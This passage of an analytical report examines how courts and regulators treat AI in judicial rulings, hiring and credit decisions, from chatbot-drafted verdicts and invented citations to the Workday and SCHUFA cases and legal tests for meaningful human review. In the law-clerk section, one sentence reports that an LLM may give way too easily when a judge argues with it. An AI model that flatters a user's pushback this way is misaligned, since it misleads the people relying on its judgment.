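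The court imposed no sanction on Wingate and didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. The plaintiffs suffered the most immediate loss, although they hadn't written the faulty order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused such a request.

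### A chatbot's words in a conviction

In 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. A sentence in the middle of the ruling was evidently a chatbot's message to its user, saying that section IV was now re-edited, without citations, and ready to copy and paste.

In October 2025, the local criminal appeals court annulled the conviction, ordered a new trial before a different judge, and referred the matter to the province's highest court. The appeals judges couldn't establish how far the trial judge had relied on AI, so they couldn't verify that the reasoning was his. They objected to this rather than to any invented precedents, because a defendant is entitled to a judge's reasons and they were unwilling to assume that this one had received them.

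The leftover sentence proves that a chatbot rewrote part of the ruling, but not that the chatbot chose the verdict. The word "re-edited" suggests that an earlier version of the section existed, which the judge may have written himself. The appeals court in effect held this uncertainty against the judge, which makes sense because only he could have kept the earlier version. The new trial also burdened people who had done nothing wrong, such as witnesses who might have to testify again.

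In Spain, prompts (the instructions a user types into a chatbot) left in a draft ruling led to a disciplinary file in 2026. Prompts can reveal more than the chatbot's reply. "Correct the grammar in this paragraph" and "give me grounds for rejecting the claim" might produce equally polished text, but only the second is a request for reasons. Even then, the judge may have studied the case file and decided to reject the claim before typing anything. A disciplinary file is not a finding of misconduct, and disciplining a judge does not give the parties a new decision.

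In 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitral award prepared with AI (2026 QCCS 1360). Delegating a decision to AI is arguably more serious in arbitration than in court, because the parties often choose and pay an arbitrator for their expertise and give up most of their right to appeal. The same year, a Quebec judgment turned out to contain invented cases, and the province's courts later issued joint guidelines on AI.

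### Errors that judges took from others

A judge who signs an AI-written ruling may not have used AI, because American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on two nonexistent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

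US judges may lawfully adopt a party's draft word for word. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised the practice but held that the findings still count as the court's own. A litigant therefore has a weak argument if she can show only that someone else wrote the ruling. She needs to show that it contains an error or that the procedure was unfair.

In Brazil, the National Council of Justice opened an investigation in 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge attributed the mistake to a staff member. In Portugal, defence lawyers suspected AI use in a Lisbon appeal ruling because they couldn't find some of the rules and precedents it cited. A false citation is a good reason to ask how someone wrote a ruling, but people also misquoted cases and copied wrong references before LLMs existed.

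A trial judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh cited four invented rulings in a property dispute. The state's High Court let the order stand because it considered the underlying legal principles correct. But when the dispute reached India's Supreme Court in 2026, the judges said that a decision based on fake rulings was misconduct, not merely an error.

### Judges who told the parties

The best-known case of a judge openly using a chatbot in a ruling comes from Cartagena, Colombia. In January 2023, the judge had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. He ruled for the child and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling.

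Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found no violation of due process because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT, so ChatGPT had not replaced him. But it warned that judges must not let AI take over their reasoning, and told the judiciary's administrative council to issue guidelines.

A federal appeals court in Mexico openly used chatbots in 2025 to calculate a security, the money a party deposits to cover the other side's possible losses. The parties can redo the calculation if the court gives its figures, but choosing the interest rate or the length of the delay may still require judgment. In Britain, the tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed in 2025 that he had used AI to summarise documents for a procedural decision. He wrote that he had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research.

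Each of these judges disclosed enough about their use of AI for the parties to challenge it. A litigant can object that the chatbot got the insurance rules wrong or that a summary omitted an important letter. The man convicted in Esquel could have made such objections only if the judge had told him which parts of the ruling came from a chatbot and what the judge had given it.

### Is the problem delegation or error?

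The Georgia court and the Andhra Pradesh High Court both focused on mistakes in the orders they reviewed. The Georgia judges vacated an order because it relied on cases that don't exist, while the Indian judges upheld one despite its mistakes because they thought it applied the law correctly. This approach is easy to apply, since anyone can look up a cited case. It also spares the parties a second trial over a mistake that made no difference.

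Its weakness is that it lets a judge delegate the entire decision as long as the text is accurate. Suppose a judge gives a chatbot both sides' arguments, asks who should win, and signs the answer after checking every citation. An appeals court that looks only for errors will find none, even though no person decided the case.

The appeals court in Esquel annulled a ruling because it couldn't verify that a human had written it. However, this approach punishes judges for carelessness more reliably than for delegating to AI. If two judges copy a chatbot's reasoning and only one deletes the chatbot's greeting, only the ruling that still contains the greeting is annulled. Annulling rulings after accidental disclosure also gives judges a reason to hide their AI use more carefully. A court that takes this approach needs to require disclosure and treat judges who disclose less harshly than those who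 don't.

Colombia's Constitutional Court asked whether the judge had decided before consulting ChatGPT. This seems the best of the three tests because it addresses who chose the outcome instead of who wrote the text. It is also the hardest to apply, because a judge may sincerely believe he had already decided, and an appeals court can rarely confirm this without dated drafts. The test is too strict if courts apply it mechanically, since a judge who reads an AI summary first and then studies the whole file may still make her own decision, although the summary could have influenced what she looked for.

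*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* doesn't fit neatly into any of these approaches. The Fifth Circuit objected to false facts and bad law, but it was also troubled that Wingate had removed the false facts and kept the result. An appeals court could apply that concern to other cases by asking whether the judge has explained why the facts and law that remain, without the invented material, support the decision. If the judge hasn't, the corrected version isn't much better than the original.

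### Rules for judges

The US federal courts' interim guidance on AI dates from 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's restraining order. The courts haven't published it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for Grassley. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI produces, and they remain accountable for it.

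Most court systems agree on those points. They differ more on whether judges have to tell anyone.

| Source of the rule | What the judge must or should do | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| US interim guidance, 2025 | Verify AI output and avoid delegating decisions | Consider whether and to whom to disclose |
| Brazil's national resolution, 2025 | Review drafts and take full responsibility | Optional in the ruling, but the court's internal system must record the use |
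| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | Check AI output and take personal responsibility | No general duty to describe research or preparation |
| Colombia's ruling T-323, 2024 | Verify AI output and keep human reasoning in charge | State how AI was used and where its results appear |

Brazil's approach is a sensible compromise. Auditors can use an internal record to see how often judges use AI and to choose rulings for closer inspection, and a judge who used it only to correct punctuation doesn't have to risk an appeal by disclosing that publicly. But litigants can't see the record, and a court's system can't log the use of a private chatbot account on a phone.

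The American guidance relies almost entirely on people checking their own work. Wingate issued the injunction that included an invented case in August 2025, shortly after the guidance went out. Neals responded to his own mistake by putting his ban in writing, which makes the rule clearer but wouldn't by itself reveal an intern who breaks it. Wingate's requirement to attach a printout of every cited case makes violations easier to detect, because a judge can see at once when a printout is missing, but it wouldn't reveal an invented plaintiff or show who thought of the argument.

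More American rules may follow. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a 24-person task force that has identified more than 60 questions about AI in the courts and prepared 30 recommendations. The task force's chairman, Judge Sidney Thomas, expected further work to appear within a year. Three appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, already use AI to check whether filings meet formal requirements. These checks can save staff a lot of time without suggesting who should win, though a wrongly rejected filing could still harm a litigant.

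Senior judges in the UK published a position statement in 2026 that commits the courts to using AI to support judges' decisions, not to replace them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes the statement as cautious but positive. The commitment is hard to test because an AI draft that proposes an outcome could arguably count as support. The Colombian requirement is more useful to a litigant because the judge must identify what came from AI.

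### The comparison with law clerks

Defenders of AI drafting point out that judges have long signed text they didn't write. Law clerks draft many American opinions, the parties don't learn which ones, and nobody considers a ruling invalid for that reason. These defenders ask why a judge who may edit and sign a draft by someone two years out of law school may not do the same with a draft by an LLM.

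One answer is that a judge can hold a clerk to account. She chooses the clerk, learns the clerk's strengths over months, and can ask why a draft leaves out an awkward precedent. A clerk who isn't sure can say so, and one who invented a case would risk their career. An LLM can also give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not explain how it produced the draft. It may also change its answer too easily when the judge argues with it, as Suttle and Lillis found with one model.

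A model's blind spot can also affect more cases than a clerk's, which affects only one judge's. Hundreds of judges may use the same model, and so may the appeals court that reviews their rulings.

This reply is more convincing about accountability than about quality. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 applied a stated legal rule more consistently than federal judges did, and a current model may well write a better first draft than a new clerk. A judge who critically checks either draft against the case file can make the decision her own.

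The comparison with law clerks also justifies less than its defenders suggest, because tradition supports getting help with writing and research but not handing over the decision. A judge who signs a clerk's draft without forming a view of the case has let the clerk decide it, and this was a problem long before LLMs. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, judges may not delegate a decision to a law clerk or a computer program.

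In the two American cases, the judges relied on assistants who had relied on software. This can be riskier than using either alone, because the judge may assume that the clerk has read the cases, while the clerk assumes that the judge's usual review will catch any mistakes. After the judges apologised, The Volokh Conspiracy predicted that some judges who delegate much of their work to clerks would not do the necessary checks. It advised litigants to check every unfavourable decision for invented citations, since this costs less than an appeal.

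### Why careful use stays out of sight

Exposed rulings are a poor sample of how judges use AI. Suppose judges use an LLM on 100 rulings and check 80 of them carefully. If its use comes to light in 1% of the carefully checked rulings and 25% of the others, the public learns of about six rulings, five of them careless. Someone who knew only about the exposed rulings would think that judges are usually careless with AI, although in this example they were careless in 20 of the 100 rulings.

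The losing side also has more reason to look for errors than the winning side. The state's lawyers found the false statements in the Mississippi order, and CorMedix's lawyer found the errors in the New Jersey opinion. A litigant without a lawyer may not know how to look up a precedent, and a party who settles soon after the ruling has little reason to try. The careless rulings that come to light are therefore likely to be ones that a well-resourced party wanted to overturn.

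Judges who use AI carefully could correct the public's impression of how courts use it by talking about their own use, but they may be criticised for doing so. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit criticised a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI to supplement his work on an election case. The appeals judges admitted that they weren't certain he meant the case before them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

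The judge was Xavier Rodriguez. JetStream, a company that sells AI security services, replied that he had run the evidence through AI only after writing his opinion, to compare the results. If so, he worked in the order that Colombia's Constitutional Court had accepted. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) contains guidelines for other judges that Rodriguez had helped to write. A less prominent judge who read the Fifth Circuit's comments could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to mention using AI. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that 1.8% of federal judges reported using AI to draft court documents.

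A chatbot may have decided a case even if the court used it carefully. If the chatbot chose the winner and a clerk verified every citation, the ruling contains no obvious mistake. As newer models invent fewer cases, fewer rulings written with AI may be discovered, even if judges delegate more of their decisions.

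## What lawsuits and investigations reveal about hiring and credit decisions

A rejected job applicant usually gets a short standard email with nothing in it to check, whereas a party who loses in court can at least look up the precedents in the ruling. Lawsuits and official investigations can force companies to hand over logs, contracts and test results. These records may be the best evidence of whether a person or an algorithm rejected the applicant. But most of what the public hears comes from complaints, which contain one side's allegations. US judges assume those allegations are true when they decide whether a case may go ahead, so a ruling that lets a claim proceed doesn't establish that they are true.

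### A hundred rejections

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and had been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts one of his examples, in which he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

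Press accounts have exaggerated how quickly employers rejected him. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* says they did so within minutes each time, but the court's summary of his complaint also includes an application to Hewlett Packard that failed the following month.

Even if software sent the 1:50 a.m. email by itself, the timing doesn't show whose rule it applied. If Unum had set a knockout question and Mobley had given the wrong answer, the platform could have rejected him at any hour without any AI. A log of what triggered the email would show whether the cause was a knockout question or a low score.

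The number of rejections is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. If an applicant has a 3% chance of an interview each time, with no bias, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among 10,000 people who each sent 100 applications, about 480 would fail every time, and they are the people most likely to sue. Judge Rita Lin, who has the case, compared Mobley's record to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. That comparison favors Mobley, because a hundred applicants would have different résumés, while any weakness in his would count against him every time. The comparison was still enough to make his claim plausible, which is all she had to decide.

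### Software as the employer's agent

Workday responded that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control of hiring, according to a company statement in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

US discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. In July 2024, Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency on the facts Mobley alleged, since he had found the jobs himself. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had handed it a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person carried out that task.

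The judge in Mobley v. Workday gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40. She said the company that made the spreadsheet software isn't the employer's agent, because its program only carries out the employer's rule. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did more, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor can't be liable either, nobody is. This is Matthias's responsibility gap, even though the vendor is clearly to blame, and the agent theory closes it by making the vendor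 liable. The example doesn't describe anything Workday did. Lin dismissed the claims that the company had discriminated on purpose, which left the claims of disparate impact.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday disclosed that a feature called Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and shows the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday maintained that this result wasn't a recommendation. Judge Lin replied that an applicant rated "low" could well have been denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject anybody by itself.

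A "low" label keeps an applicant from getting an interview only if the recruiter relies on it. The order does not establish how often recruiters did so.

### An age group of 15,000

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a "collective" for the age claim alone. People receive a notice and join only if they choose to. Reporters get this order wrong more often than any other; it did not approve a class action. The standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and the order's only effect is that the notice goes out.

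The group consists of people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. The spreadsheet rule applies here too, so the group excludes people whom the software screened only by the employer's own criteria.

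Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, and warned that there could be hundreds of millions of plaintiffs. In July 2025 Lin included applicants assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features from a company that Workday had bought, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026. It is now in dispute how many of them the software had scored.

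Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. Workday asked to appeal that ruling immediately, but she refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 decided which claims survive. It did not give the go-ahead for a class action, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* presented it that way. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, gives the details. Claims under California's discrimination law survived because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff's claim that such tools can count signs of medical leave or recovery against an applicant also survived. Lin threw out an Asian American plaintiff's race claim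 and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

### Workday's attempt to split up the plaintiffs

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action over alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one finding about its effects would apply to the whole class.

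Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that two firms built the three features at issue and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is "no evidence" that the AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

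According to the filings, the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the AI features and nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday says that applicants report the same results from both groups: rejection or silence. If so, fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the AI, many of the rejections have some other cause, and a large number of rejections isn't enough to show that a biased algorithm was responsible.

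Similar outcomes for older applicants at employers with and without the AI features are not evidence that the features are harmless. Most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere, so the two groups would look alike even if the AI made matters considerably worse for older people. Suppose 95 of 100 older applicants fail at employers without the feature and 98 of 100 fail at employers with it. Nearly everyone in both groups would report rejection, but the chance of success would be less than half as high with the feature, at 2% instead of 5%. To measure the effect, an expert would need success rates by age at both kinds of employer, preferably including rates from before and after employers switched the feature on.

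Lin has set a hearing for 9 March 2027. Infobae reports that if she dissolves the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the claims of those who joined but leave them free to sue individually. Few would do so, because one lost job application rarely justifies the cost of a federal lawsuit. As of early December 2026, no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that it rejected Mobley.

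### A hidden score as a consumer report

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring platform large employers use, in a California state court. They allege, without raising the question of bias, that Eightfold collected data about them beyond what they had submitted, gave applicants a match score from 0 to 5, and never told them. According to the complaint, employers often discard low-scoring candidates before a person looks at them.

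Their argument rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. If the score is a "consumer report", Eightfold and its customers had to tell applicants about it and get their permission, and applicants had a right to see it and dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the score was unfair or even that anyone relied on it heavily. Damages for each wilful violation range from $100 to $1,000, so one violation for each of a million applicants would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

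Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to a statement quoted in Mondaq. The source of the data matters legally because, as National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) points out, the law exempts information about a company's own dealings with a person. The article adds that a vendor may not count as a reporting agency if it doesn't assemble information to supply reports to others. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* objects more broadly that a firm doesn't become a credit bureau by selling database software.

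The comparison with a database is the weakest part of that objection. A database returns what the employer put into it, whereas a match score is a new assessment of the applicant produced by someone else's model. Lin's spreadsheet example relies on much the same difference. The objection is stronger if each employer runs the tool on its own files, because the employer is then arguably assessing its own applicants with software it bought.

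The plaintiffs also cite guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that extends the law to hiring scores, according to National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026). The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so it will carry less weight. On 1 October, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the case as a test of whether the theory works.

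A win for Kistler would tell applicants more about who decides than a win for Mobley would, because it would give them the right to a copy of the report before an employer rejected them based on it. An applicant who saw that she had scored 1.2 out of 5 still wouldn't know whether a recruiter had read her résumé, but she would know that she had been scored and which mistakes to dispute.

### Credit refusals that regulators took apart

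European regulators have found out more about credit decisions than American plaintiffs have about hiring decisions, partly because regulators can demand that companies explain their process. In 2025, Austria's data protection authority decided a case about the credit bureau KSV1870. A customer had applied for a contract with an energy company, which accepted the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed what happened in that minute and found that no human had been involved.

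The finding rests on the reconstruction. The minute alone wouldn't have proved it, because an employee can click "refuse" in a few seconds and a company could call the click a review. The *Mobley* case still has no such finding about the 55 minutes at Unum. A credit bureau can also argue, as Workday does, that it only supplies a score and its customer decides. The EU's top court had already limited that defence in the SCHUFA case.

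Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in the same year. Its software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit records, and the company didn't adequately explain the decisions when they asked why. The fine punished that failure to explain and doesn't bar the company from letting software refuse applicants. The commissioner didn't publish the company's name, so other refused applicants can't tell whether the case concerns them.

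Investigations can also clear a company. In 2019, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women by Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card. The bank assessed spouses separately, and spouses who share their money can still have different credit histories. The department also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

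Hansson's story was true as far as anyone knows, but it wasn't representative of how the bank treated women. The same could turn out to be true of Mobley's. The New York investigators had the full set of applications, approved and refused, which is the evidence needed to test a claim of disparate impact. Their conclusion applies only to one bank's model from before the era of LLMs.

### People sold as AI

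Companies that use software to reject people have reasons to say that a person decided, while companies seeking investment have an incentive to say that software did work people actually did. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million for the app, which was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping site. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

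The start-up Joonko said it used AI to help employers find candidates from underrepresented groups. In 2024, prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, accused its founder, Ilit Raz, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million. They alleged that she had invented customers, revenue and testimonials, and produced forged contracts and bank statements when an investor grew suspicious. These charges concern the business more than the software, so they don't establish how Joonko chose candidates or whether its AI worked.

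Neither indictment is a finding, but both give reason to doubt the label "AI-powered" in a survey or a sales brochure. A vendor's claim that software ranked the candidates needs the same proof as an employer's claim that a recruiter did. The two false claims also carry very different risks. An investor who paid for AI and got a call centre can calculate her loss and has the support of prosecutors, but an applicant who was promised human review and got none may never find out, and would struggle to put a value on the missing review.

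### Why the files stay closed

Most of the records needed to settle the *Mobley* case exist. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's skills-match result. Combined with the time of each rejection, these records could show whether an applicant had a score before the employer acted, but not whether a recruiter had looked at it.

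Workday's customers own their applicants' data, and their contracts bar Workday from using it except under a court order. In May 2025, Lin thought this exception would probably allow Workday to identify the people who should receive the notice. A year later, when the plaintiffs demanded the applicant data as evidence, a magistrate judge ruled that the exception didn't give Workday control of it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some employers who received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

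This weakens Workday's point that there is no evidence the AI scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs have to prove their case, so they may well lose without that evidence. But when the company that hosts the data doesn't have to produce it, the lack of evidence is a poor reason to believe the AI didn't score them.

The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without disclosing the results. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise other companies to have their lawyers direct such tests so that the results can stay secret. This is sound legal advice, but it means the most careful measurements of these tools may be the least likely to become public. The plaintiffs did win access to the reports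 Workday files with the government about its own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, cites experts who suggest that there have been few lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use AI on them. One applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, found out by applying twice. After an immediate rejection, she submitted the same application with a later birth date and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle and denied wrongdoing.

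Her two applications were a correspondence experiment with a sample of one, but they were better evidence than a hundred ordinary rejections because only the birth date had changed. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on who had written the age limits or whether anyone had reviewed the rejections. Private settlements often require confidentiality as well. Companies sometimes settle weak claims to save legal fees, but they have more reason to settle when a trial would make damaging logs public.

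## What the law counts as a human decision, and who is liable

A rejected person's rights can depend on whether a human reviewed the rejection. EU and UK law give people extra protection when no human was meaningfully involved, and California and Colorado have each defined what a human reviewer has to do. These rules can treat the same borderline case differently.

A credit bureau gives a loan applicant a low score, and the lender's software recommends refusal. A loan officer opens the file and confirms the refusal ten seconds later. She has some training and is free to approve the loan instead. At 240 words a minute, she can read 40 words in that time, which is enough to notice that an applicant is 16 and too young to borrow, but not to check three years of bank statements. In this example, the refusal depends on the bank statements.

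### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

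In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company can still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

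Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't escape the ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button, even though a literal reading of the word would allow it. Human oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

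The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the software's findings, but it didn't show what qualified the reviewers or how much their assessment had counted. The judges considered their part little more than symbolic. On the same day, the court found that Ola, a rival company, also made automated decisions about its drivers and had to explain them.

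The Uber ruling is a warning to any company that keeps poor records, because the GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply. A lender that had only a ten-second entry in a log would struggle to show that its loan officer had considered the bank statements, so her click would probably count as a token gesture. The refusal might still be lawful under the contract exception, but the applicant could then demand a real review.

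### When the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

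According to the German court that referred the case to the CJEU, a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

Otherwise, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation of her score. SCHUFA could have refused to explain its method on the grounds that it hadn't made a decision. The bank would have had to explain its own decision if that was automated, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this by applying Article 22 to SCHUFA, which has the information.

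The ruling also weakens the defence that a loan officer quickly clicked to confirm the decision. If the lender's staff confirm nearly every refusal that the score suggests, the bureau has made an automated decision before the loan officer opens the file. This holds even if she spends ten minutes on each application, as long as she almost always follows the score.

The CJEU set no percentage for "almost always". According to a 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, the judgment depends on the German court's factual finding about how banks behaved. A lender that refuses 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants probably draws strongly on the score, and one that refuses 55 probably doesn't. By any sensible threshold, the Chinese loan officers who approved thousands of borrowers against their AI's advice would not count as drawing strongly on it. To judge a single refusal, a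 court would need the lender's record with other applicants, which the refused applicant doesn't have.

How far the ruling applies to hiring is less clear. SCHUFA decided for itself what data to collect and how to score people. Vendors of hiring software often process applicants' data on an employer's instructions, in which case the employer has the duties under Article 22 of the GDPR. A vendor that builds its own profiles of applicants and sells the scores to many employers looks much more like SCHUFA.

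### What the company has to explain

People subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this phrase in a February 2025 case. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know why.

The company that made the automated assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a borrower's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a formula or a list of every computing step isn't enough, because few people could understand it. A useful explanation might tell the borrower that two missed payments lowered her score the most, and that she would have passed with only one.

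The word "actually" matters because what Dun & Bradstreet told the customer about her profile might not have matched the profile that led to the refusal. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This right has the same weakness as the ban. If a loan officer actually studied the file, the lender doesn't owe the applicant this explanation, even if its software strongly influenced the officer.

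### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but relaxed it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.

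The definition is close to what European regulators already required, but its consequences are milder. The general ban is gone, and strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Otherwise, a lender can automate refusals if it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Parliament didn't define "meaningful". Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, written before the act, requires reviewers to weigh up the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, adds that review should be timely. The loan officer has the authority but weighed up almost nothing, so her ten-second review would probably fail this test. With Parliament's approval, the government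 can also issue regulations that declare particular kinds of review meaningful or not, so a future minister could raise the standard or accept the ten-second click.

The same act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The loan officer had such an opportunity, so her click would be enough under this test. A button to intervene would also be enough, even if nobody ever pressed it. Parliament is unlikely to have written two tests if an opportunity were always enough, so the ordinary rule probably requires more.

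British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, because the CJEU issued it after the UK left the EU. A British credit bureau can therefore argue more easily that only the lender made a decision.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency adopted the most precise definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". As quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires the reviewer to:

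- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The loan officer meets the third condition and perhaps the first, but she can't have analysed the bank statements in ten seconds, so her review doesn't count as human involvement. A business in this position must notify people before using the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out and request information about how it was used on them. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

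The rules cover decisions about loans, jobs, housing, education and health care, but California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law. So the rules will probably help rejected job applicants more than borrowers. If software passes only 50 of 1,000 applicants to a recruiter, her careful review of those 50 can't count as human involvement in rejecting the other 950.

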